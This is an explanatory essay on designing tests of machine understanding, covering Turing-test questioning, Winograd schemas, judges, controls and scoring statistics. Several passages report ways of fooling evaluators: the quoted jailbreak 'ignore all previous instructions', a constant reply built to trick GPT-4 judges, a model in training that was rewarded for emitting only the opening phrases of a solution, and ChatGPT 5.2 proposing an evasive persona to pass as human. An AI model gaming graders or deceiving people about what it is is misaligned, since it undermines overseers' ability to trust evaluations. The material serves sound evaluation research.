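Hiding the answers from the questioner achieves little if the questions are small talk, and most people trying to identify a machine ask that kind of question. In the games in which GPT-4.5 beat real people by playing a 19-year-old, Jones and Bergen found that interrogators used small talk 61 per cent of the time, asking about the witness's day, job or hobbies. In half of the games they asked about feelings, opinions or experiences, or tested the witness's sense of humour. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent.

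Interrogators were right most often when they said something strange to see how the witness would react, or tried a "jailbreak", a message such as "ignore all previous instructions" that is meant to override a model's instructions. The more popular approaches were less accurate, and questions about the weather or human experiences worked worst. Some of the most reliable reasons people gave for their verdicts concerned how directly a witness handled questions. One interrogator, for example, complained that a witness "always asks question back". This ranking of approaches is rough, because few people made strange remarks and those who did may have been better interrogators.

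These figures are about telling a person from a machine, which is a different task from testing understanding. Another of the most reliable reasons for calling a witness human was that it *didn't* know something. An interrogator trying to spot a machine can therefore ask about an obscure treaty and count a correct answer as a sign of one, even though it is also evidence of ability. Similarly, a model that drops its teenage character when told to has revealed that it is a machine, but it has also understood the instruction. Someone testing understanding can look for direct answers, as the successful interrogators did, and ignore whether the witness seems human.

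The questions can be straightforward. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fairly unsubtle questioning was enough to expose every program entered for the Loebner Prize in the 1990s. At first, though, the contest's rules against trickery discouraged judges from asking such questions.

### Making the witness commit itself

A good question can be answered only with a specific claim that a reader could check against the question. For example, a tester might type, "I left my keys in my coat pocket, hung the coat in the hall and walked to work in a jumper. Where are my keys?" The answer is "in the hall." The reply "Have you lost them again?" might get a laugh in ordinary conversation, but it doesn't answer the question.

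Closed questions like this work best when there are many tempting wrong answers. A guesser gets a yes-or-no question right half the time, so a correct answer can at most double the odds that the witness understands. With ten equally tempting answers, a correct one can multiply the odds by up to ten. Questions that ask where, which or how many are therefore better than yes-or-no questions.

The tester can then change one fact. "Suppose I had worn the coat to work" changes where the keys would be, while "suppose the coat had been green" does not. A program that has only linked "keys" with "hall" will fail the first variation. The second exposes a program whose replies change whenever the wording does, as ELIZA's often did. A tester needs both variations because understanding a situation includes knowing which details don't matter.

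A follow-up can also ask for reasons. In 1949, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that a machine would not equal the brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, "and not by the chance fall of symbols". Turing replied with his imagined oral examination on a sonnet. He doubted that Jefferson would still call the machine "an easy contrivance" if it could defend its sonnet under sustained questioning. Turing took "an easy contrivance" to mean something like a recording of a person reading a sonnet, with a switch to turn it on.

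Turing's examiner builds each question on the reason the witness gave for the previous answer. A program with one stock remark about metre would correctly reject "a spring day", but the same remark would be wrong for "a winter's day", which scans.

Asking for reasons can also help a witness whose answer looks wrong. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) tested recent models on "strange stories", short tales in which people often say things they don't literally mean. The models' scores were close to perfect. Two models missed a father's sarcasm about a messy kitchen, but their reasoning shows they had considered sarcasm and decided that he had only looked at the part that was already clean. This is a poor reading of the story, since he could hardly have missed the mess, but a tester who saw only the final answer could not tell whether the models had misread the story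 or didn't know what sarcasm is.

Returning to an earlier statement tests whether the witness has kept track of the conversation. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012) observed that Loebner Prize transcripts were full of puns, quotations and emotional outbursts, with hardly any clear answers. An interrogator could only respond by going back to the witness's earlier statements, and five minutes was too short for that.

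For example, a tester might mention early on that her sister can't eat nuts, and later agree when the witness suggests pecan pie for a lunch with friends. Ten messages later, she asks it to suggest a pudding for her sister's birthday. If the witness suggests a lemon tart, that may be luck, so she asks why it didn't suggest the same pudding as before. To answer, the witness has to combine two earlier messages. MGonz, the insulting program that responded only to the latest message, could not have done this.

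Finally, a tester can ask for a definition and then ask the witness to use it, since a correct definition doesn't show that the witness can apply it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme, the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to write in that scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme, although it recognised that they didn't when asked about the result.

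### How much a few questions can show

A test of ten questions can be strong even though it covers very little of what a system might have to deal with. Daniel Dennett's essay *Can Machines Think?* (1985) illustrates this with a test for great cities. A city passes if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a certain French fish dish for lunch. Those things don't make a city great, but a city that offers all of them almost certainly has a great deal else, because they are hard to support without a large and varied population. Similarly, a machine that could answer whatever an interrogator chose to ask would need a vast number of other abilities.

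The inference fails if the town knows the list, because a small town that badly wanted to pass could hire some musicians, a few athletes and a cook, and rent a cheap Rembrandt. The questions must therefore be unrestricted, so that nobody can prepare for only the ones on a list. *Turing Tests* (Firschein, 1986), a summary for a mailing list on artificial intelligence, reports Dennett's conclusion that the unrestricted test is "plenty strong if well used" and that weakened versions are everywhere.

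"If well used" is a separate condition that testers can easily overlook. Dennett's argument doesn't apply to the 1991 Loebner Prize, which restricted what judges could ask. It also doesn't apply to many of Jones and Bergen's games, because most of the interrogators stayed with small talk even though they had no such restriction. Readers should judge a test by the questions the interrogator actually asked, as shown in the transcript.

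Dennett, in *Turing's Brainchild*, also compares the Turing test to the net on a basketball hoop, which turns a delicate judgement into an indisputable result. Conversations rarely produce results that clear. Levesque and colleagues pointed out that two people can read the same long transcript and disagree about the verdict, and they designed a test whose result would not be open to dispute.

### Winograd schemas

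A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in only a word or two and contain a pronoun that refers to something different in each. It is named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who published the first example in 1972. In the best-known schema, one sentence is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big," and the other ends with "small" instead. The witness reads one of the sentences and has to say which object "it" refers to.

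An object doesn't fit when it is too big for its container or the container is too small for it. Here the trophy is supposed to go inside the suitcase, so "too big" must refer to the trophy and "too small" to the suitcase. The witness has to choose one of the two nouns, so it can't get credit for answering with a joke or a question.

The two sentences differ only in the changed word, so word order doesn't help. A program that always chose the first noun would be right about one sentence and wrong about the other. The test includes one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so any trick that ignores the changed word should score about 50 per cent.

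Levesque and colleagues also tried to exclude questions that a program could answer from word associations. They rejected a sentence about women who stopped taking pills because "they were pregnant", since pills can't be pregnant and a program could answer without reading the rest. In "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", they replaced the racecar with a delivery truck because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. They hoped to make the questions "Google-proof", so that a large collection of text would be of little use to a program.

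Good schemas were hard to write. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the original collection, could produce about three an hour. They still seemed worth the effort in 2016, when the best of six programs in the only contest solved 58 per cent of a set of similar pronoun problems. By November 2019 a language model with extra training on thousands of similar problems had reached 90.1 per cent on the standard collection of 273 sentences, where people score about 95 per cent.

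In February 2011, Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would lead engineers to find clever techniques for it "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the challenge's three authors, conceded that he and other early critics had been right. They considered the test natural for people and easy to mark, but not an adequate test of common sense.

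### The shortcuts that remained

Other researchers found that 37 of the 273 sentences still contained associations that their writers had missed. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People repair roofs far more often than trees, so a program can correctly choose the roof without working out what happened.

In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found subtler clues by removing most of each sentence. They gave a trained model fragments such as "because it is too large" and asked it to choose between two answers, here the trophy and the suitcase. No person could work out the answer from the fragment alone, but the model was right 65 per cent of the time, well above chance.

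They also gave credit for a schema only when the model got both sentences right. The same model scored 89.7 per cent when each sentence was marked separately, but only 79.4 per cent when marked by pair. The share of failed pairs (20.6 per cent) is exactly twice the share of wrong sentences (10.3 per cent), so each failed pair must have contained exactly one error. The model must therefore have chosen the same noun in both sentences of those pairs, even though the changed word should have changed its answer. Marking the sentences separately had given it credit for one lucky answer in each failed pair.

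Models without the extra training did no better than chance under this stricter marking, so Elazar and colleagues concluded that most of the apparent progress came from practice on similar problems. A tester should therefore mark a question and its variation together. If the two call for different answers and the witness gives the same answer to both, its one correct reply is very weak evidence that it understood the question.

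Some of the schemas had also leaked into training data. In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) note that RedPajama, a public collection of text for training models, contains 58 per cent of the original schemas. They also reworded sentences from WinoGrande, a much larger successor to the original set. All ten models they tested did worse on the new wording. The largest Llama 2 model, for example, fell from 78 to 70 per cent.

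Memorisation explained little of the drop. But Gevers and colleagues had also changed how they scored the models. For the original sentences, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the words after each possible answer. For the reworded ones, they compared the probabilities of the answers themselves. Some of the drop could therefore come from the scoring rather than the rewording.

All these models are far weaker than those of late 2026, which can usually both say which object is too big and explain why the trophy doesn't fit. The schemas' history shows that a test can rule out evasion completely and still reward something other than understanding, but it doesn't show that current models rely on the same shortcuts.

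Critics suggested early on that programs should explain their choices, but the designers of the Winograd schemas decided against it because they had no clear way to mark the explanations. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) raises the same difficulty about free-form explanations. Kocijan and colleagues later thought it might be necessary to give up easy marking. Among other things, they suggested probing a system's understanding interactively, which is close to the oral examination Turing proposed and the schemas were meant to improve on.

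### Defining a concept and using it

GPT-4o's failed rhymes come from a study of why exams that work for people may not work for models. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will make the same mistake when defining, recognising and writing haikus. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out every misunderstanding a person is likely to have.

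They call such a set of questions a keystone. In their notation, an interpretation f labels every possible example of a concept as valid or invalid, and f\* is the correct interpretation. A set of questions S is a keystone if, for every interpretation f that a human might hold,

if f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

The guarantee covers only human interpretations. If a model can misunderstand a concept in a way that no person would, it may answer everything in S correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a "potemkin", after the sham villages that supposedly impressed Catherine the Great.

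To look for potemkins, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined them correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. The researchers then tested whether a model that had defined a concept could recognise examples of it, write one that met certain conditions, and edit a passage so that it did or didn't qualify as one.

| Task after a correct definition | Published potemkin rate | Answers that were wrong |
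|---|---|---|
| Recognising examples | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Writing an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The first row shows double the actual error rate. Guessing gives the right answer half the time on the recognition task, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make 1 mean "no better than guessing". *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this inflates the numbers and makes the tables confusing. Doubling is a legitimate way to allow for guessing, but a reader could easily take 0.55 to mean that the models were wrong more than half the time.

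The study's bigger gap is that it gives no scores for people. Mancoridis and colleagues argue, with examples, that a person who could define these concepts would not make such mistakes. But some pupils can recite definitions they can't apply, which is why teachers hold oral examinations. The models' errors may well be stranger than the pupils', but without human results nobody can say how much more common they are.

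The LessWrong post is more favourable about another of the study's measures, incoherence. The researchers asked a model to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether the result was an example. With the doubling removed, GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time, compared with about 1.5 per cent for o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering.

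A consistent model can still be wrong. In a further test, the models wrote new questions, answered them correctly or deliberately wrongly, and then marked the answers. o3-mini gave unexpected marks about 33 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for GPT-4o. In one published case, a version of Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then disagreed with its own answer. The researchers count every such case as a failure of understanding, although some might come from a badly worded question or a slip in writing the deliberately wrong answer.

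Nobody appears to have repeated the study on the strongest models of late 2026. Their error rates are probably much lower, given how well recent models did on the strange stories, though that is a different kind of test. The method is useful whatever the current rates are, because asking for an example takes only one more message and a system can't answer by repeating a memorised definition.

### A script for one topic

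*The next Turing tests* (José Hernández-Orallo et al., *Science*, August 2026) argues against using likeness to humans as the standard for AI. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from CHIA, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, lists three questions for evaluators to ask instead: whether a system's strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role, whether working with it empowers people, and whether its use benefits society. A short conversation can't settle the second or third, but it can help with the first if the tester takes the questions from the job the system will do.

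Suppose a library wants an assistant that can explain its lending rules. The tester gives the witness the following rules, which include an invented term so that a memorised definition won't help:

- A loan lasts 14 days. A reader can renew it once, for seven more days, unless somebody else has reserved the book.
- The fine for a late book is 20p a day, up to a maximum of £3.
- A book is "stranded" if it is overdue and somebody else has reserved it.

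The tester adds that Asha borrowed an atlas on 1 March and didn't renew it, then asks ten questions in order.

| | Question | Answer | Reason for asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | When was the atlas due back? | 15 March | It has one checkable answer, and a guesser has many dates to choose from. |
| 2 | Asha returned it on 20 March. What did she owe? | £1 | The witness has to combine the due date with another rule. |
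| 3 | What if she had returned it on 4 April instead? | £3 | One changed fact brings in the maximum. Multiplying 20 days by 20p gives £4. |
| 4 | How did you work that out? | 20 days late would cost £4, but the maximum is £3 | A correct figure may be a guess, and a wrong one may be a slip in counting days. |
| 5 | What if it had been a cookery book, returned on 20 March? | £1 | The kind of book doesn't matter, so the answer should match question 2. |
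| 6 | In your own words, what is a stranded book? | One that is overdue and that somebody else has reserved | It provides a definition for the next two questions to test. |
| 7 | Ben's book is overdue, but nobody has reserved it. Carla's is due tomorrow, and Dev has reserved it. Ed's is overdue, and Fay has reserved it. Which are stranded? | Only Ed's | The witness has to apply both parts of the definition. Ben's and Carla's books each meet only one. |
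| 8 | Change one fact so that Carla's book is stranded. | Make it overdue | The witness has to find the missing condition, which it can't do by repeating the definition. |
| 9 | What did you say Asha owed on 20 March, after she renewed the atlas? | £1, but she didn't renew it | It returns to an earlier answer and includes a false statement for the witness to correct. |
| 10 | How many pages does the atlas have? | There is no way to tell | It catches a witness that always produces an answer. |

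"I don't know" is a good reply only to the last question, so a program that always said it would get one answer out of ten right. In a casual chat, the same program might pass for a shy teenager. A program that always said "£1" would be right about questions 2 and 5, so the tester should give credit for those only if the answer to question 3 is also right.

Question 9 can distinguish between two mistakes. If the witness replies "nothing", it has probably accepted the false statement and worked out a new answer, since a renewed atlas would not have been due until 22 March. If it replies "£1" without mentioning the renewal, it has remembered the figure but missed or ignored the false statement.

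The tester should ask question 4 regardless of the witness's answer to question 3, because asking it only after a mistake would hint that the answer was wrong. The tester should also change the names, dates and amounts before every test. Otherwise the answers may end up in a model's training data, as the Winograd schemas did, or a programmer may prepare for the questions, as Jason Hutchens did when he programmed HeX to joke about sums.

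A leading model of late 2026, answering as itself, would very probably get all ten right. That would be good evidence that it can follow a few simple rules, but weak evidence that it can handle the library's real rulebook. For a harder test, the tester can ask the same ten kinds of question about cases where several of the real rules interact. For instance, Asha might renew the atlas on the last possible day, an hour after another reader tried to reserve it and the website crashed.

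## Judges, controls and scoring

Good questions produce checkable replies, but the tester still has to decide who checks them, what to compare the system with and how to score them. A poor decision on any of these can make an evasive system look good.

### Who should judge

Ordinary people are the right judges if the tester wants to know whom a machine could fool, but they often look for the wrong things, even when they know the subject well. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) describes a three-party test in Finnish, in which 36 people tried to tell ChatGPT 5.2 from another Finn. They cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human in 23 judgements, of which two were right, 15 were wrong, and six were unsure. In earlier, similar games between people, language had been the most reliable clue, because outsiders could be identified by how they wrote. The judges were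 fluent in Finnish but had an outdated idea of what a language model could do with it.

Experience with AI may help a little. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed people a short story and two replies to it, one by a human and one by GPT-5. Frequent chatbot users were better than others at picking out the machine's reply but no better at picking out the human's, even though identifying one also identifies the other.

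In a test of understanding, judges have to decide whether each reply answers the question correctly, so they need to know the subject or have a good answer key. They don't need a theory about who is speaking, and such a theory can get in the way, as it did when psychiatrists explained away PARRY's mistakes.

### Asking the questions or reading the transcript

*Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025) found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between interrogators, who could follow up a suspicious reply, and people who only read the transcripts. In 616 two-party Turing tests, students questioned either a person or a machine for up to five minutes. Another 50 students then each read 50 of the transcripts. The interrogators were right 64 per cent of the time and the readers 60 per cent.

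An earlier study by the same group found a gap of 16 points, but its readers and interrogators came from different populations. The later study is the better comparison because it drew both from the same student population at the same time. Its result doesn't show that follow-up questions are useless. Rathi and colleagues suggest that the interrogators may not have known which questions would be most revealing, and someone who spends five minutes on small talk gains little from being able to choose the next question.

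Someone has to question the system live, but other people can mark the replies later, without knowing which system wrote them. Two people can also mark the same transcript independently, which is impossible if the only judge is the person who held the conversation.

### Language models as judges

Rathi and colleagues also gave the transcripts to GPT-4o, which was right only 49 per cent of the time. Newer models do much better. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) used 557 pairs of transcripts from the three-party tests in which GPT-4.5 had played a 19-year-old. The live interrogators had picked the human in 55 per cent of these pairs, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 78 per cent and GPT-5.5 in 76 per cent. Both models are newer than GPT-4.5 and may have had similar output in their training data, so they might do less well at judging models of their own generation.

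The persona also made them less accurate. Opus was right about machines 96 per cent of the time without the persona and 59 per cent with it. The human interrogators' accuracy fell from 69 to 40 per cent. GPTZero, a commercial program that detects AI text from its statistical patterns, was right 89 per cent of the time overall and did well against the persona. But it was right only 59 per cent of the time about ELIZA, which both language models identified as a machine every time. A tester should therefore test an automatic judge on the kinds of reply it will have to assess, including very bad ones.

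Small changes to the task can matter too. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4 tended to choose whichever reply came first. It also favored longer replies whether it was asked to find the machine's or the human's, so it did worse than guessing when asked to find the human's. GPT-5 did not have these problems and outperformed people on both tasks. Anyone who uses a model as a judge can easily check for these faults by swapping the order of the replies and rewording the question.

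### One witness or two

In a two-party test, a judge's accuracy depends partly on the proportion of witnesses that are machines, which statisticians call the base rate. A judge who always says "human" scores 80 per cent if 80 per cent of the witnesses are human.

In the transcript study, for example, 64 per cent of the games had a machine witness, and GPT-4o called 81 per cent of all witnesses human. The fifth column below gives the accuracy the same judges would have had if half the witnesses had been human.

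| Judge | Right about humans | Right about machines | Accuracy in the study | Accuracy with equal numbers | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live interrogators | 71% | 60% | 64% | 66% | 0.8 |
| Transcript readers | 73% | 53% | 60% | 63% | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 25% | 49% | 59% | 0.7 |

The last column separates a judge's ability to tell the witnesses apart from any general leaning towards one verdict. The formula is

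d′ = z(share of humans called human) − z(share of machines called human)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A judge who can't tell the two apart calls the same share of each human and scores zero. GPT-4o called 92 per cent of the humans human, but also 75 per cent of the machines, which gives 1.41 − 0.67, or about 0.7. On this rough calculation it could tell them apart about as well as the readers could. Its low accuracy came mostly from saying "human" too often in a study where most witnesses were machines.

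A three-party test fixes the base rate, because every game has exactly one human and one machine. A judge who thinks everybody sounds human still has to choose, and will be right 50 per cent of the time by guessing. This only works if the organisers enforce the choice. In 2014, Eugene Goostman's judges talked to one human and one machine side by side but could mark both as human.

A test of understanding can pair the system with a human without asking markers to guess which is which. Both answer the same questions in the same role, and markers score each reply without knowing who wrote it. The comparison shows how many of the system's failures a competent person would share.

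### Following Turing's rules

In *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (2025), Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues argued that nobody had yet run the test as Turing described it. They put interrogators in a separate room with two laptops, one for each witness, and set no time limit. They excluded computer scientists and philosophers from the games with the machine. They also ran Turing's original game between a man and a woman, as a benchmark for the machine.

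The machine, GPT-4-Turbo, clearly failed. Interrogators identified it in 36 of 37 games (97 per cent), after an average of 14 minutes. In the other version of the game, they identified the man in 16 of 37 games (43 per cent), after an average of 24 minutes.

Yet in a five-minute, two-party test in 2024, Jones and Bergen's interrogators had identified GPT-4 only 46 per cent of the time. The tests also differed in other ways, so the stricter rules may not fully explain the difference.

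| Machine | Form | Time | Manner the prompt asked for | Identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (Jones and Bergen) | Two-party | 5 minutes | Young, terse, slangy | 46% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Temtsin and colleagues) | Three-party | No limit | Formal, up to two sentences | 97% |
| GPT-4o (Jones and Bergen) | Three-party | 5 minutes | None in particular | nearly 80% |
| GPT-4.5 (Jones and Bergen) | Three-party | 5 minutes | Introverted 19-year-old, slangy | 27% |
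| ChatGPT 5.2 (Segersven and Henttonen) | Three-party | No limit | Casual Finn aged 18 to 35 | 47% |

The Finnish test also had three parties and no time limit, and its games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but its judges did no better than chance. So a strict format doesn't always expose a machine. The three machines that people found hardest to identify all had casual young characters. The formal character had contradictory instructions to write formally and make frequent grammatical errors. Its prompt also told it to pause before answering, which a language model can't do by itself, so speed may have given it away unless the software added a delay. The models also differ, and only an experiment that changes one thing at a time could show how much each difference matters.

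Temtsin and colleagues found no significant link between the length of a game and whether the interrogator was right. This doesn't show that a five-minute limit is harmless, because the interrogators stopped when they felt ready and only four of the 74 games ended within five minutes.

After the researchers explained the experiment to ChatGPT 5.2, it wrote the prompt for its own Finnish character. To make the witness seem human, it suggested having the witness sometimes forget details, answer evasively and be unsure. Chatbot programmers had arrived at similar evasive personas over the years.

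### Include a system that understands nothing

Every conversational test should include a control system known not to understand, because its score shows how well a system can do on the format alone. If the control passes as often as the system being tested, the result is uninformative. In the transcript study, readers judged GPT-4o with a slangy prompt to be human in 84 per cent of their verdicts. They identified the control, ELIZA, as a machine 88 per cent of the time, which helps to rule out carelessness or a tendency to think everything sounded human.

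ELIZA's score is also a more useful baseline than zero. It won 23 per cent of Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, so a model that wins 25 per cent has barely improved on it. The Finnish test compared ChatGPT only with people, so we don't know whether its judges would have identified ELIZA as a machine.

ELIZA asks questions like a therapist, so it is a poor control for a model that plays a bored teenager. Judges should have the same reasons to excuse odd replies from the control as from the system being tested. RANDOM-PARRY met this requirement for PARRY because it printed PARRY's own sentences in random order.

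Tests of more practical skills need controls too. τ-bench tests whether AI agents can serve customers while following a company's rules. For some tasks, such as a request for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the agent should refuse and leave the booking database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) points out that scoring relied mainly on the state of the database, so an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks and 6 per cent of the retail tasks. *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* (Kang, 2025) reports that a do-nothing agent outscored o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model.

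The remedy is to score agents only on the tasks the control can't pass. If an agent passes 50 per cent of the airline tasks, including the 38 per cent that doing nothing would pass, it has passed 12 of the remaining 62 percentage points, or 19 per cent. The designers could also require the agent to tell the customer why there will be no refund, so that an agent that says nothing would fail.

### A constant reply that beat real models

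Automatic judges need their own control. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) entered a "null model", a program that gives the same reply to every prompt, in three popular benchmarks in which GPT-4 marks other models' answers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the null model won 86.5 per cent of comparisons against a GPT-4 model after an adjustment for length, compared with 57.5 per cent for the best verified real model at the time. On MT-Bench, the null model scored 9.55 out of 10.

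The reply contained no answer. Zheng and colleagues had designed it to confuse the judge about which part of the text was the question and which was the answer, then improved it by trial and error. A human marker would have given it no marks. Simpler constant replies, containing only self-praise, won less than 1 per cent of comparisons. A tester who tried only those would have concluded that the judge was sound, so a judge that passes one control may still have weaknesses which that control doesn't test.

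The researchers tried two defences, neither of which worked reliably. They kept the judge's exact instructions secret, releasing only reworded versions, and filtered out replies with statistically unusual text.

People can run into the same weakness without trying to cheat. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a model that, during training, stopped solving problems and produced only the opening phrases of a solution. The model judge kept rewarding it, even though the judge had the correct answers for comparison. Many other strong judges made similar mistakes. The researchers made some judges more robust by retraining them on adapted data, but judges that resist known tricks may still fail on new ones.

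For most testers, a judge that scores empty replies too highly is a bigger worry than deliberate attacks. Before relying on a model as the judge, they can test it with a blank reply, a polite stock phrase and a correct answer to a different question. If the model gives marks to any of these, a person should do the judging.

### A scoring sheet

Markers need a way to record that a reply contained no answer. Four codes are enough. The examples are replies to a question about the library book from the previous section, "When was the atlas due back?" The correct answer is 15 March.

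| Code | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive and right | Commits to an answer that matches the key | "The 15th of March." |
| Responsive and wrong | Commits to an answer that doesn't match | "The 22nd." |
| Evasive | Takes up the question but commits to nothing | "Ha, are you going to fine me?" |
| Unrelated | Would fit a different question as well or better | "I've always preferred dogs." |

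Markers should first decide whether the reply commits to an answer, and only then compare it with the answer key. Otherwise they may give credit to a charming reply that never clearly answers the question.

Suppose a system answers 20 questions, and markers code six replies as right, four as wrong and ten as evasive. Someone who counts only the wrong replies may report that the system did well 80 per cent of the time.

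| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replies without a visible error | 16 ÷ 20 | 80% |
| Right when it gave an answer | 6 ÷ 10 | 60% |
| Evasive | 10 ÷ 20 | 50% |
| Questions answered correctly | 6 ÷ 20 | 30% |

The last figure should be the main result reported. Counting visible errors can rank a worse system above a better one. Suppose a second system gives a definite answer to all 20 questions and gets 12 right and eight wrong. It has a visible error in 40 per cent of its replies, so it looks worse than the first system, although it answered twice as many questions correctly.

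Two people should code the replies independently and report how well they agreed. Some of their agreement will be luck, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Segersven and Henttonen sorted their judges' reasons into five categories and agreed on 61 per cent of 178 cases. They settled the rest by discussion. Chance would have produced about 28 per cent agreement, so kappa was 0.46, which is moderate. Coders using a written answer key should agree more than that, and if they don't, the questions are probably too vague.

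### When "I don't know" deserves credit

Sometimes "I don't know" is the correct answer, as it was to the question about the number of pages in the atlas. In those cases, the marker should code it as responsive and correct. The test should also include similar questions that do have answers, to catch a system that says "I don't know" to everything.

When the question does have an answer, "I don't know" is not a success, but it may be better than a mistake. Some examiners handle this with negative marking. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points. A witness who is right with probability c can expect to score

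c − k(1 − c)

by answering. This is above zero only if c is greater than k ÷ (1 + k). With k = 1, it pays to answer when the witness is more than 50 per cent sure. With k = 3 the threshold is 75 per cent, and with k = 9 it is 90 per cent. If wrong answers cost nothing, a guess always pays, so ordinary marking encourages systems to bluff.

Segersven and Henttonen scored their human judges 1 for a correct verdict, −1 for a wrong one and 0 when the judge chose the lowest level of confidence.

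The penalty can decide which system wins. If the ten evasions in the example count as honest admissions, then with k = 1 the first system scores 6 − 4 = 2 and the second scores 12 − 8 = 4. With k = 2, they score −2 and −4, so the first, more cautious system wins. The order changes at k = 1.5. The tester should therefore choose the penalty before the test and tell the witness what it is. The penalty should depend on how much harm a wrong answer would do, since a wrong due date costs a reader a small fine but a wrong dose of medicine could kill someone.

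A dodge shouldn't get the same score as an admission of ignorance. A reader who sees "I don't know" will look elsewhere, but may not notice that the answer is missing if the system replies with a joke. Markers can split the evasive code into plain admissions, which score zero, and dodges, which count as wrong.

Even a plain admission of ignorance may come from habit or a persona. The tester can check by asking the system the same questions in a new conversation and insisting on a best guess. If it gets 60 per cent right on the questions it answered before and 10 per cent right on those it declined, it evidently had some ability to tell which questions it couldn't answer. If it gets 60 per cent right on both, its admissions did not indicate which questions it would get wrong.

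### How much 30 verdicts can show

Goostman's ten judges out of 30 come to 33 per cent, but another 30 judges would probably have given a different figure. A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in about 95 of 100 such experiments. For a proportion p from n verdicts, one good formula is Wilson's:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

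For 10 of 30, this gives roughly 19 to 51 per cent. The result is compatible with fooling one judge in five or half of them, so it doesn't show whether Goostman's true rate was above 30 per cent. With 100 of 300, the range would be 28 to 39 per cent. The scoring example has the same problem, since six right answers out of 20 give an interval of about 15 to 52 per cent.

The formula assumes that the verdicts are independent. The 2,500 verdicts in the transcript study came from only 50 readers, so one reader's gullibility affects 50 verdicts. The Finnish researchers avoided this problem by reducing 178 judgements to one score for each of the 36 judges.

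The researchers then compared the judges' 36 final verdicts with chance. Seventeen were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided, an average score of 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. This didn't differ significantly from zero, so ChatGPT passed by the rule they had registered in advance. But the 95 per cent interval for the average runs from about −0.30 to 0.36. If nobody had been undecided, that would correspond to judges being right 35 to 68 per cent of the time, so the test could easily have missed a real ability to spot the machine.

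Under a rule like this, a machine passes more easily when the experiment is small. Even if eight of ten judges identified it correctly, the result would not differ significantly from guessing. Temtsin and colleagues make a related mistake when they suggest that future testers could replace the game between a man and a woman with a benchmark of 50 per cent, because their result of 43 per cent (16 of 37) didn't differ significantly from it. The confidence interval around that result runs from about 29 to 59 per cent, so the true benchmark could be well below 50.

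### Testing for equality

A tester can use an equivalence test to support a claim that two things are equal. The tester first decides how large a difference would matter. For a three-party test, this might mean counting a win rate between 40 and 60 per cent as close enough to 50. The tester then tries to reject two possibilities, that the true rate is 40 per cent or lower and that it is 60 per cent or higher. To do this, the tester calculates a 90 per cent interval and checks whether all of it lies between 40 and 60. The interval is 90 per cent rather than 95 because each possibility is tested separately, with a 5 per cent risk of error.

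If the machine wins 15 of 30 games, the interval runs from 35 to 65 per cent, which is too wide to show equivalence even though the result is a perfect tie. An exact tie would need 68 games to show equivalence. Since results rarely come out exactly even, a tester who wants an 80 per cent chance of confirming true equality needs about 215 games.

UC San Diego described LLaMa-3.1's win rate of 56 per cent in the five-minute games as "statistically indistinguishable" from that of the people it faced. It did about as well in the 15-minute games, winning 84 of 151, with a 90 per cent interval of 49 to 62 per cent. That range includes 50, so the games don't show a difference from 50 per cent, but it also extends above 60, so they don't show equivalence within ten points. If the tester only wants to know whether the machine does nearly as well as people, only the lower limit matters, and LLaMa would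 pass that easier test because the whole range is above 40.

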